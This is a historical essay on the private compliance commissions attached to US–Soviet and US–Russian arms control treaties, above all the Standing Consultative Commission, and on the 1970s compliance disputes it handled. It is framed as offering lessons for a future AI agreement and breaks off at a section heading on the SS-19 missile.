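# Private Compliance Commissions in US–Soviet and US–Russian Arms Control, and What They Offer an AI Agreement

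## The treaties and the commissions attached to them

From 1972, the United States signed a series of agreements with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, that limited both sides' nuclear weapons and their defences against nuclear attack. Each of the main agreements had a commission, made up of a small delegation from each government, that met in private to discuss how the agreement was working and whether either side was breaking it. The commissions had no judge, and neither delegation could outvote the other, so they could settle a complaint only if both governments accepted the settlement. Two rival states that made an agreement about artificial intelligence would probably also lack a court that both accepted, and the arms control commissions show what governments managed without one.

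### Why rivals wanted a standing place to ask questions

Suppose American satellites photograph a large new hole at a Soviet missile base. It may be a silo for a missile that the Soviet Union has promised not to build, or it may be harmless. Under many multilateral treaties, an international organisation would collect the facts and rule on them. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) points out that the two countries never created such an organisation for their own agreements. Each government gathered its own evidence and reached its own conclusion.

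Without a commission where it could ask about the hole, the American government would have had poor choices. It could say nothing and let the suspicion grow. It could accuse the Soviet Union in public, perhaps wrongly, and on evidence it would rather not show. Or it could take the drastic step of leaving the treaty, usually on six months' notice.

Soviet secrecy made such puzzles likely. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told senators in a closed hearing that the Soviets treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving up any of it (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979, declassified transcript).

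The idea of a standing commission came up at the start of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), whose preliminary session ran in Helsinki from 17 November to 22 December 1969, according to the United Nations' *Bilateral Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)* (1975). According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short official history, the reasoning was that problems "would inevitably arise" under any agreement, and that a continuing process for discussing them would make the agreement more likely to last. An updated version, which the US government sent the Senate in 1979 while a new treaty awaited approval, says instead that problems "might possibly arise".

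The official accounts differ slightly on who proposed the commission. According to a State Department report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing, the United States proposed it and the Soviet Union agreed. The histories name no proposer, but they record that both sides thought it would probably be useful and soon included it in their draft treaties.

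The result was the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments formally established in December 1972. Its charter covered questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about the hole without first alleging a violation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the commission could not impose sanctions. Neither it nor any of its successors was a court.

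### What the agreements limited

The two sides signed their first pair of agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars used to destroy strategic ballistic missiles in flight. The logic was that if neither country could stop the other's missiles, neither could attack and expect to escape retaliation. The introduction to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* describes this as each country leaving the other's retaliatory force able to get through.

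The treaty therefore allowed each side only two defended areas, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow and the United States kept a site beside its missile fields in North Dakota, which went inactive in 1976, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. The treaty also required any new radar for early warning of missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could track incoming missiles as they flew over it and help guide interceptors.

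The other 1972 text, the Interim Agreement, set cruder limits on offensive weapons. It barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based long-range missiles) after 1 July 1972. It also capped launchers for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The Soviet Union could have up to 950 SLBM launchers, but any above 740 had to replace older launchers, which it then had to dismantle by agreed procedures.

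The later agreements went further. SALT II covered bombers as well as missile launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of missile. According to Podvig and Woolf, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) cut the number of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half. New START continued to limit these weapons after START I lapsed.

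| Agreement | What it limited | Dates | Commission | How each side checked compliance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences: two areas each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per area | Signed 26 May 1972; in force 3 October 1972; ended 13 June 2002 after US withdrawal | Standing Consultative Commission | National technical means | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Interim Agreement | Launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs | Signed 26 May 1972 | Standing Consultative Commission | National technical means | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
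| SALT II | Launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs; heavy bombers | Signed 18 June 1979; never took effect, for want of ratification | Standing Consultative Commission | National technical means, plus an agreed data base of each side's forces | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| INF Treaty | All ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Signed 8 December 1987; in force 1 June 1988; ended 2 August 2019 | Special Verification Commission | National technical means, data exchanges, and on-site inspections until 2001 | Podvig and Woolf |
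| START I | Long-range missiles and bombers, and their warheads | Signed 1991; in force 1994 to 2009 | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | National technical means, data exchanges, on-site inspections | Podvig and Woolf |
| New START | Long-range missiles and bombers, and their warheads | Signed 2010; expired February 2026 | Bilateral Consultative Commission | National technical means, data exchanges, on-site inspections | Podvig and Woolf, on the commission |

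The commissions changed less over these decades than verification did. Under the 1972 charter, the parties would "consider" compliance questions. Under Article XIII of the INF Treaty, which Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) reproduces, they would meet to "resolve" such questions whenever either side asked. "Resolve" is stronger than "consider", but the parties still had to settle the questions themselves.

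In the 1970s each side monitored the other from a distance, but the INF Treaty allowed inspectors into each country. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for five more. Each could also station inspectors permanently outside one missile assembly plant in the other country. Those rights ran out in 2001, and the ban on the missiles stayed in force for another eighteen years with only remote sensors to check it. Under START I the two governments exchanged data and notifications about their forces, and their inspectors checked the data on site.

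Inspections gave the commissions better facts to argue over, but each government still analysed the results itself, so the inspections did not produce an impartial finding.

### National technical means

"National technical means" is the treaty phrase for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors when it uses them to gather intelligence on the other side's compliance. According to the physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, the ABM Treaty set the precedent of openly accepting these methods and banning interference with them.

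These sensors shaped what the early agreements could limit. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, which would have needed extensive inspection on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union refused, giving verification as its reason, though Graybeal suspected that it also disliked negotiating while it was behind. Around 1966 American planners shifted their focus from missiles to launchers. A government can hide a missile in a building, but a silo takes a long time to dig and can't be moved. The agreements of the 1970s therefore counted silos and submarine tubes as a stand-in for missiles.

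Counting from space works only if the other side does not obstruct it. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each government agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. The Interim Agreement contained the same commitments.

Both promises had limits. The ban on interference protected only sensors that a state operated in line with generally recognised principles of international law. It also allowed both sides to develop anti-satellite weapons, as long as they did not use them on satellites used to verify the treaty.

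The ban on concealment was even looser. It covered only deliberate concealment that impeded verification of an actual provision, and it did not require either side to change its existing construction or overhaul practices. The parties would have to argue over whether a roof over a silo was there to keep off snow or to hide the silo from satellites. They would also have to argue over the coded radio signals from Soviet missile tests. The State Department's 1979 report said that coding would violate the Interim Agreement only if it impeded verification, and that so far it had not.

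Graybeal defended this vagueness. He told the senators that a precise list of forbidden kinds of concealment would have shown the Soviets which signals American intelligence relied on, and that a broad phrase left more room to challenge whatever they did next. Podvig and Woolf are more critical, and trace many of the early compliance disputes to vague or ambiguous treaty language. Both points seem right, because vague wording makes complaints easier to raise but harder to resolve.

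### From monitoring to response

A compliance dispute moves through four steps: monitoring, verification, raising the question, and response. Graybeal distinguished monitoring from verification, which people often treat as the same thing, because different people carry them out and are responsible for them.

In the American system, intelligence agencies handled monitoring, which meant describing activity such as the construction of a new silo or the operation of an air defence radar during a missile test. Policy officials handled verification, which meant judging whether that activity complied with the agreement. They had to compare the description with the treaty text and with any agreed statements, which recorded how both sides interpreted a provision. A unilateral statement, in which one side declared its own interpretation, did not bind the other. The Federation of American Scientists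 describes the same division under the INF Treaty, where inspectors and satellites supplied information and national political leaders made the final judgment.

Many suspected violations were explained before the United States raised them with the Soviets. In 1975 American analysts investigated signs that the Soviet Union might have "blinded" US satellites, perhaps with lasers, which would have broken the promise not to interfere with them. They concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken gas pipelines, so there was nothing to raise, but the American press later reported the episode as a violation.

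If the doubt remained, the President decided whether the United States should raise it, on the advice of an interagency working group. Asking a detailed question revealed to the Soviets how much American satellites could see, and Graybeal regarded Soviet uncertainty about this as one of the best deterrents to cheating. But he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising and defending a complaint. He wanted questions raised as soon as the facts were straight, because delay bred suspicion and might tempt the Soviets to test American resolve. Questions were usually raised in the commission, though ambassadors and heads of government could also raise them.

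A commission is useful for modest responses to a complaint. The complaining government could accept an explanation and close the matter, the other side could stop or correct what it was doing, or the two could clarify the rule in writing. If these fail, the complaining government can act without anyone's consent by going public, strengthening its own forces or leaving the treaty.

Monitoring is also judged by whether it leaves time to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them, even if it could not detect every violation. Graybeal told the senators that people differ on which violations are significant, because someone who believes that a small surviving force is enough to deter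 an attack can tolerate gaps in monitoring that would alarm someone who doubts it.

### Ambiguities, technical breaches and material breaches

What a government asks for will depend on how grave it thinks the conduct is, and three terms mark the differences.

An ambiguity is conduct that may or may not break the agreement. In 1973, for example, the United States saw new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which turned out to house launch-control posts, not missiles.

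A technical breach breaks a rule, usually a detailed one, without giving the violator a real military advantage. In 1976, for example, the Soviet Union admitted that it had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. The United States pressed for exact compliance, but Graybeal thought that monitoring every detail of nearly demolished launch sites wasted intelligence resources.

In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty over a ground-launched cruise missile. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end the treaty. Russia denied the charge.

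No one outside the two governments could say with authority which of these terms applied, and the answer often depended on facts that only the accused side had. The State Department's report illustrates this with the 1973 silos. If the Soviet Union had meant them for missiles, they would have violated the ban on new launchers in Article I of the Interim Agreement. The Americans could not tell from overhead, early in construction, whether the silos were for missiles, so they asked the Soviet Union.

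## How the Standing Consultative Commission was set up and worked

The commission's charter was Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, which listed seven tasks for the two governments. Robert Buchheim, who followed Graybeal as US commissioner in 1977, put the full list into the record of the 1979 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In shortened form, the governments would use the commission to:

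- (a) consider questions about compliance, and related situations that might be ambiguous;
- (b) provide, voluntarily, information that either side thought necessary for confidence in compliance;
- (c) consider unintended interference with national technical means;
- (d) consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty;
- (e) agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems where the treaty required it;
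- (f) consider proposals for making the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- (g) consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Five of the seven items committed the governments only to "consider" something. Under item (b) each side could refuse to give information, so neither could use the commission to demand a document or a visit. Item (c) dealt with accidental interference, since Article XII already banned deliberate interference, which a government could raise as a compliance question under (a). Only item (e) called for an agreed result, and it led to the commission's first agreements.

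The Interim Agreement had no list of its own. Its Article VI told the parties to use the same commission in the same way.

### The memorandum and the regulations

The treaty left the commission's practical details for later. According to Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, which draws on the limited public record, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, proposed a few days before the signing that the two delegations settle these details early in the next round of talks. Smith had in mind four or five people on each side, meeting three or four times a year.

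A joint working group drafted the founding document, the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* (1972), over the following winter. The US and Soviet governments signed it in Geneva on 21 December. Its six short articles gave each side a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thought necessary. The commission would meet in Geneva at least twice a year. It would also meet whenever either commissioner asked, after reasonable notice. The memorandum added a third agreement to the commission's work, a 1971 accord on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

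The same working group then wrote the regulations, which the commissioners signed at their first official meeting on 30 May 1973. There were only nine, each a sentence or two long. Under paragraph 3, the commissioners would tell each other in advance, "when possible", what they wanted to discuss, but either could raise any matter within the commission's competence at a meeting without warning. Paragraph 4 let them send each other written or oral messages between sessions. Other paragraphs had them take turns as chair, let them form working groups, and made each side pay its own costs.

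Under these rules, neither government could stop the other from calling a session or raising a subject. A government with a complaint needed the other's consent only for an outcome. It had no guarantee of a useful answer, but it could keep asking between sessions. Graybeal testified that in practice the two sides gave notice of their topics and used the messages to develop their positions.

### The privacy rule

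Under paragraph 8, the commission met in private and could make its proceedings public only "with the express consent of both Commissioners". Senator Frank Church, who chaired the 1979 hearing, took this to mean that the United States could not publish anything unless the Soviet commissioner agreed.

Graybeal disagreed with him, calling the paragraph "very controversial" and saying that its negotiators had made clear, on the record, that no commissioner had a veto over his government. The US government could release the commission's results, or even its proceedings, if it decided that doing so was in the American interest.

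The wording of paragraph 8 fits Graybeal's account, because it restrains the commission and does not mention the governments. But Graybeal was speaking for himself and from memory, and Buchheim had just described the rule to the same senators without mentioning any exception. The Soviet government evidently expected more restraint than Graybeal's reading required, since it objected when the United States published a paper on compliance in 1978.

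Both Americans thought privacy had helped. Buchheim said the Soviets would tolerate almost any language behind closed doors, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same charge in public. Graybeal thought privacy let the two sides discuss an ambiguous situation without outsiders immediately concluding that someone had violated the agreements and that they were falling apart. He wanted privacy while an issue was unresolved, and thought the government should reconsider whether to publish the results afterwards.

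Secrecy limited what Congress and the public could learn about the commission's work. Six congressional committees received any specific understandings the commission reached, but not all its minutes. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that the public heard specific accusations of Soviet cheating but only general assurances that the commission had resolved everything, and that people were more likely to believe the accusations. Buchheim conceded that he had no complete answer to Americans who disliked the secrecy.

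### Delegations, sessions and meetings

The American commissioner, Graybeal, was a civilian who had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missile and space programmes, and his deputies were generals. The Soviet commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, was a general, and his deputy, Viktor Karpov, was a diplomat. Each delegation also had an executive secretary, a deputy executive secretary and advisers. According to Everard, the American advisers came from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the intelligence agencies.

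The CIA's history lists eight sessions between May 1973 and May 1976. Most lasted between five and eight weeks, and the longest took eleven. Business took place at several levels:

- Plenary meetings brought the full delegations together.
- Smaller meetings usually brought together the commissioners, their deputies and the executive secretaries.
- Working groups drafted texts.
- The executive secretaries dealt with each other on procedure and substance between meetings.

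The meetings generally alternated between the Soviet mission in Geneva and an annex of the American one.

The United States requested the short special session of 28 January to 13 February 1975 to discuss compliance. Graybeal said that the Soviets agreed to it without serious reservations, and that it was the first time anyone had raised compliance issues in the commission. The commission had spent its first year and a half mainly writing procedures, although it is now remembered for handling complaints.

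In 1979 Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that complaints took up only a small fraction of the commission's discussions, and that most of the time went to implementation. He said the time spent on complaints was split roughly evenly between American and Soviet conduct because the Soviets insisted on it. If their own activities got too much attention, he said, they would find something for the Americans to defend. The number of questions each side raised is therefore a poor guide to how well the other was complying.

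### How an American question reached Geneva

By 1979 an American complaint had to pass through several committees before a commissioner could raise it. The intelligence agencies, coordinated by a steering group, compared what they had collected with the terms of the agreements. If the information suggested a compliance question, it went to the Standing Consultative Commission Working Group, an interagency body under the National Security Council's Special Coordination Committee. The working group studied the facts and set out options. Difficult cases could go to the heads of the departments and agencies, or to the National Security Council.

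The President then decided whether to raise the matter. If he chose to, the commissioner took it to Geneva under instructions the President had approved. The same groups in Washington guided what the commissioner said there afterwards. Buchheim stressed that neither he nor his staff chose which complaints to make.

Muskie asked whether the government had written criteria for these choices. Buchheim offered some common-sense rules. A question had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement, and it should not endanger intelligence sources, be trivial, or take more intelligence effort than the subject was worth. Beyond that, he thought officials had to judge each case separately. Graybeal compared the decision to a chess game, in which the player must think several moves ahead, and he wanted officials to look at America's own programmes before accusing the Soviets.

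This care took time. The Soviet Union began testing a new missile, the SS-19, in April 1973, but the United States did not raise it in the commission until early 1975. Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's SALT Support Staff, explained that analysts could not at first measure the missile's volume with any precision. Graybeal added that officials then debated how to approach the problem.

Senator John Glenn also suspected a political motive for delay. He argued that an administration that had campaigned hard for a treaty would not want to announce violations soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, because an unanswered question would fester and undermine the agreement the administration wanted to protect. That is a good reason to raise questions early, but a President might still delay. Congress had limited means of checking for such delays. Its committees could see intelligence monitoring reports,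 but they did not receive the minutes of the interagency group, where officials might recommend not raising a question.

The Americans worded their questions to protect intelligence. A senior intelligence officer on the delegation advised the commissioner on what he could safely reveal. Graybeal warned that the Soviets might use the discussions to find out how the Americans had learned something, or how much they had missed. He worried most about discussions of telemetry, the radio signals from missile tests. If American security was at stake, he said, the government could show its photographs, as it had during the Cuban missile crisis, but it had not yet needed to in these discussions.

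### The route to the Soviet leadership

The Soviet process is much harder to reconstruct, but the American delegation's declassified minutes from June 1974 offer one good view of it (Standing Consultative Commission, 1974). The delegations were finishing rules for dismantling old weapons. On 5 June the commissioners exchanged nearly complete drafts in a fifteen-minute meeting before lunch. They had yet to agree on one paragraph about where each country could dismantle the missile submarines it had replaced.

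On 17 June Graybeal called a meeting at short notice. Washington wanted the commissioners to initial the texts in Geneva so that the two governments could sign them at the upcoming Moscow summit. Graybeal had orders to finish by the next day if possible. Ustinov replied that he was expecting instructions from "hour to hour" and could say no more until they arrived.

Karpov telephoned at half past ten the following night to say that Moscow had answered. Half an hour later the commissioners met at the Soviet mission, where Ustinov read out his government's proposed wording. Under it, each country would dismantle the submarines only at shipyards that built and repaired submarines. The Soviet yards would have to be on the northern or Pacific coast, and the American ones on the Atlantic or Pacific coast.

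Graybeal accepted this but asked to add the words "or destruction" after "dismantling", and Ustinov agreed immediately. Ustinov then told him that Moscow had authorised the initialling too. Graybeal said he was ready to initial, and put on record that the Atlantic coast included the Gulf coast. The commissioners waited while staff typed the last pages and compared the English and Russian versions. The commissioners initialled the documents in the early hours of 19 June and closed the session with champagne.

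Before parting, they agreed to tell the press that they had met for one hour on 18 June and two hours on 19 June. They would leave out the times of day because the unusual hours might start speculation. The American press release did not mention the new procedures.

On this evidence, Ustinov could settle a small change of wording himself but needed Moscow's approval for the paragraph. Everard similarly reports that the delegation answered to an interagency group in Moscow, which decided by consensus and sent written directives to Geneva. He says the delegates could not discuss anything outside those directives, and concludes that the Soviet side used the commission more to pass messages than to negotiate.

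Compliance questions probably went higher than that group. Graybeal said the Soviet commissioner preferred to discuss the more sensitive ones with him in a very small group, though they still handed over formal statements. The commissioner hinted that these matters went to "the highest level", which Graybeal took to mean the Politburo and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Howard Stoertz, a senior American intelligence official, believed that a very small circle in Moscow decided both weapons plans and arms control policy. All this is American inference from Soviet behaviour and hints, but it suggests that questions raised in Geneva reached people who could change what the Soviet armed forces were doing.

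### The dismantling procedures of 1974

The documents that Graybeal and Ustinov initialled that night were the commission's first product. One set covered ABM systems and the other offensive missiles. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed both in Moscow on 3 July 1974.

The offensive set filled a gap in the Interim Agreement. The agreement required the Soviet Union to dismantle old launchers in exchange for some of its new submarine launchers, but it did not define "dismantled". Without a definition, a crew might remove a missile and lock the silo door, then reverse both steps in a week.

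The Standing Consultative Commission wrote procedures that closed off that possibility with a general test. A dismantled launcher had to be unable to fire a missile, any attempt to restore it had to be visible to the other side's national technical means, and restoring it had to take a time "not substantially less" than building a new one. The State Department's 1979 report described the rule as stricter, requiring restoration to take substantially longer than new construction. But the actual text was enough for its purpose. If an old silo takes about as long to restore as a new one takes to build, a government gains little by cheating with the old silo, and the other side has about as much time to detect the work by satellite as it would for a new one.

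The detailed steps for a silo were as follows:

1. The owner removed the missiles, warheads and mobile equipment from the site.
2. It dismantled the fixed equipment for launching, lifting and fuelling missiles, and took that away too.
3. It dismantled or destroyed the silo's doors, door rails, exhaust ducts, launch tube and headworks.
4. It left the hole open for six months, after which it could fill it with earth.

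The last step was necessary because neither side had inspectors on the ground. Each needed an open hole and enough clear days to photograph it. For a submarine, the owner could scrap it, cut out its missile section or, on some older nuclear-powered boats, remove the launch tubes along with the surrounding parts of the hull. The owner had to do this work in the open and keep the missile hatches open throughout, again so that the other side could photograph it.

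The timetable for dismantling old launchers started from an event that both sides could observe, the start of the replacement submarine's sea trials. The procedures defined this as the submarine's first trip under its own power away from the harbour where it was built or fitted out. Work on the old launchers had to begin by that day and finish within four months of it for land-based launchers, or six months for old submarines. The separate ABM procedures gave each side three months from the start of work to dismantle surplus launchers at test ranges.

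Each government also had to report its progress at the start of the commission's twice-yearly regular sessions. These reports could correct the other side's intelligence. McCrory told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American analysts once expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the threshold, but the Soviets reported 23. The United States checked and found the Soviet figure correct. The Soviets were still within the rules, because they had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers.

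The Americans supplied most of the detail, which was in their interest because, as Graybeal said, only the Soviets were dismantling. He estimated that the United States got about 80 per cent of what it first asked for.

In his closing statement on 19 June, Ustinov asked for the Soviets that the texts be kept secret. Five years later, Graybeal said the procedures were still secret at Soviet request because of what they revealed about launchers and the work done on them. Both sets of procedures are now public.

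They were nevertheless binding from the day of signature, with the same force as any other international agreement, Graybeal told the senators. The executive branch had sent them to the relevant committees for information but had not sought Senate approval, because they implemented existing limits and added no new ones. The protocols also allowed the commission to amend the procedures. The two governments could therefore turn a phrase in an agreement into exact engineering requirements, and later revise them, without reopening the agreement. Over the next two years they used the same method to write rules for replacing ABM components and for sending urgent warnings under the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

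After the Soviet Union missed the four-month limit in 1976, Muskie asked whether violating the procedures also violated the agreement they implemented. McCrory replied that the deadline appeared only in the procedures, and that he would leave the legal question to lawyers. Graybeal said that the Soviets had clearly violated the procedures, but that he knew of no Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement.

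## The compliance questions of the 1970s

By July 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance questions with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had raised six in return. The State Department described all fourteen in the report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing. These questions are the evidence for Graybeal's verdict on Soviet compliance.

The first questions were caught up in American politics. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper for President Gerald Ford, Kissinger (1975) reported that the United States had just raised four questions at the commission's special session and that the press was already speculating about them. At the meeting on 5 March, according to the record at the Ford Presidential Library, he named four issues for discussion: the volume of the SS-19 missile, possible testing of an air-defence radar,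 unexplained silos, and concealment. He also complained that Senator Henry Jackson was using loopholes in the 1972 agreements to build a case against the Vladivostok Agreement, the outline of SALT II that Ford and Brezhnev had settled the previous November.

A question could end in four ways. The accused side could stop what it was doing, the complaining side could accept an explanation, the two sides could clarify the rule, or they could set the question aside without settling it. The table is based on the State Department's account, with a few details from the hearing.

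| Question | What prompted it | Provision | Raised | Answer | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: launch-control silos | New silos of unfamiliar design, 1973 | Interim Agreement, Article I | Early 1975 | Protected launch-control posts | Explanation accepted, early 1977 |
| US: concealment | Sharp increase in concealment of weapons programmes, 1974 | Interim Agreement, Article V; ABM Treaty, Article XII | Early 1975 | Not reported | Activity stopped growing, early 1975 |
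| US: SS-19 missile | Replacement for a "light" missile, but much larger | Interim Agreement, Article II; US unilateral statement | Early 1975 | No agreed definition of "heavy" | Set aside for the SALT II talks |
| US: SA-5 radar | Signs of an air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles, 1973–74 | ABM Treaty, Article VI | Early 1975 | No forbidden test; range safety and instrumentation allowed | Activity stopped soon afterwards |
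| US: ABM test launchers | Inaccurate Soviet report that dismantling had followed the rules | 1974 procedures | After July 1974 | Not reported | Set aside, with a US request for more care |
| US: Kamchatka radar | New ABM radar at a missile test range, October 1975 | ABM Treaty, Article IV | After October 1975 | Test range already there in 1972 | Rule clarified |
| US: late dismantling | 41 old launchers behind schedule, early 1976 | 1974 procedures | 1976; the Soviets spoke first | Delay admitted | Activity stopped: backlog cleared |
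| US: net at a test range | Large net over a test silo, early 1977 | Interim Agreement, Article V | 1977, first in the SALT II talks | Agreement not applicable | Activity stopped: net removed |
| Soviet: Minuteman shelters | Larger shelters over US missile silos from 1973 | Interim Agreement, Article V | By 1976 | Protection from weather | Activity reduced in 1977, stopped in May 1979 |
| Soviet: Atlas and Titan I launchers | 177 retired US launchers, some largely intact | 1974 procedures | Early 1975 | Obsolete and outside the agreement | Set aside in mid-1975; exempted in SALT II |
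| Soviet: Shemya radar | Large new radar in the Aleutian Islands | ABM Treaty, Article III | 1975 | Verification, space tracking and early warning | Explanation apparently accepted |
| Soviet: privacy | Press reports and a US paper on compliance | Commission regulations, paragraph 8 | By 1976; again in March 1978 | Public need for information | Set aside |
| Soviet: Malmstrom radar | One detail of the dismantling of an unfinished ABM site in Montana | 1974 procedures | After late 1974 | Explanation and photographs | Explanation apparently accepted |
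| Soviet: US radar network | Two large new early-warning radars, added to existing ones | ABM Treaty, Articles I and VI | October 1978 | Early warning, with some space tracking | Explanation noted |

### The unexplained silos

The silos that American analysts noticed in 1973 numbered about 150, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critique of an earlier State Department paper on compliance. The Soviet Union had about 1,618 permitted ICBM launchers, so the new silos could have added nearly a tenth to the force if they held missiles. Like missile silos, they were cylindrical and had doors designed to blow away and the kind of suspension used for launchers.

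The Soviet delegation replied that the silos were launch-control posts, built to withstand attack, from which crews would command the missiles. The answer gave American analysts a definite claim to check against later intelligence. The two sides discussed the silos again in 1975 and 1976, and new intelligence supported the Soviet answer. The United States closed the discussion in early 1977 but kept watching for anything that might justify reopening it.

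The Heritage Foundation was not fully satisfied. It thought the Soviets were unlikely to have risked installing 150 illegal missiles where the United States would surely find them, but it wanted to know whether they had dismantled the old control posts. If the old posts still worked, the Soviets could in theory use the new silos for something else, perhaps with little warning. The State Department had established the silos' purpose at the time, but only continued monitoring could show whether that purpose changed.

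### The SA-5 radar

Graybeal ranked the question about the SA-5 radar as the most important to US security of the eight American questions. The SA-5 was an anti-aircraft missile, and the ABM Treaty did not limit air defences. If the Soviets could make it intercept ballistic missiles too, they would have a missile defence outside the sites the treaty allowed. Article VI therefore banned both sides from giving air-defence equipment that ability or testing it "in an ABM mode".

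During Soviet missile tests in 1973 and 1974, the United States saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking the missiles as they re-entered the atmosphere. The State Department considered whether the Soviets were using the radar to record the tests accurately, to start upgrading the SA-5, or to collect data for a new system. An upgrade would have needed many more tests, of a different kind, and visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system. American intelligence saw no such changes.

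The United States had also weakened its own case. The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode", so on 7 April 1972 the American delegation had announced its own definition. It covered radars that took measurements of a cooperating target during re-entry, but exempted those used for range safety or instrumentation (recording what happened on a test range). The Soviets now said they were using the SA-5 radar for these exempt purposes. Graybeal, who thought the American statement "may have hurt us", recalled that the Soviets mentioned it. Buchheim recalled that they took care to stay consistent with such statements without referring to them.

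The radar activity stopped shortly after the United States raised the matter. The complaint may have persuaded the Soviets to stop, or they may have finished what they were doing. They admitted nothing. Melvin Laird, who was US defence secretary when the two sides signed the treaty, called their explanation disingenuous and said the Soviets had cheated, in a *Reader's Digest* article that the CIA kept under the heading *Reply to Senator Percy*.

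Still, stopping the activity dealt with the danger, since the Soviets could hardly turn the SA-5 into a missile defence without more tests. In 1978 the two sides also agreed on what testing "in an ABM mode" meant. Suspicion about other radars continued. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that a Mr Beard had alleged the Soviets twice tested the radar of a newer air-defence system, the SA-10, in an ABM mode.

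### The 41 late launchers

By early 1976 new submarines had obliged the Soviet Union to dismantle 51 old launchers, and 41 were behind schedule. The United States had decided to raise the delay, but the Soviet delegation brought it up first. It cited technical problems and promised to finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers start sea trials until then. Since the time allowed for dismantling ran from the start of sea trials, the pause kept the backlog from growing.

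The Soviets had to report their progress to the commission anyway, which may help explain why they spoke first. But Stoertz, the senior intelligence official, thought the admission had been difficult for them and must have needed approval from the highest leaders.

The two American accounts of what followed conflict. According to the State Department, the Soviets kept both promises, apart from minor discrepancies in procedure. Jack Anderson, a newspaper columnist citing CIA documents, wrote in September 1979 that the Soviets had lied in June about finishing and had not scrapped the launchers until October.

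Senator Church read the column to the witnesses. Graybeal conceded that the Soviets had missed the deadline but did not believe they had ever had too many working launchers. McCrory said he had no evidence that they had. The declassified transcript contains no direct reply about October. The two accounts could both be partly right if by June the launchers could no longer fire missiles but crews had not completed every required step.

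### The shelters over Minuteman silos

Graybeal thought only one Soviet complaint raised during his time as commissioner was "real and legitimate". It concerned the shelters that American crews put over the silos of Minuteman missiles, the main US ICBMs, while working on the silos. From 1962 to 1972 these shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 crews began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet as they modernised the silos and strengthened them against attack. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, and each stayed up for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

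The Soviets argued that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment under Article V of the Interim Agreement. The United States replied that their only purpose was to keep out the weather. The exemption for existing construction practices also helped the American case, since the United States had used shelters for years before the agreement. But a Soviet analyst could fairly point out that the new shelters were almost four times the size of the largest old ones.

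In early 1977 both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that interfered with verification, and the United States cut the size of its own by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still impeded verification. The Americans answered that they had always complied and needed to do nothing more.

The Soviets raised the issue again in November 1978, this time in the SALT II negotiations. They said the shelters made it harder to tell launchers for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from launchers for those with several warheads. The United States never admitted a breach, but it stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the SALT II text banned shelters that impeded verification.

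The Soviets responded in much the same way when the Americans complained about a Soviet net over a test silo. They said the Interim Agreement did not apply, then took the net down. In both cases a government could address the other's concern without conceding that it had done anything wrong, which probably made it easier to change what it was doing.

### The SS-19 and the limits of the commission

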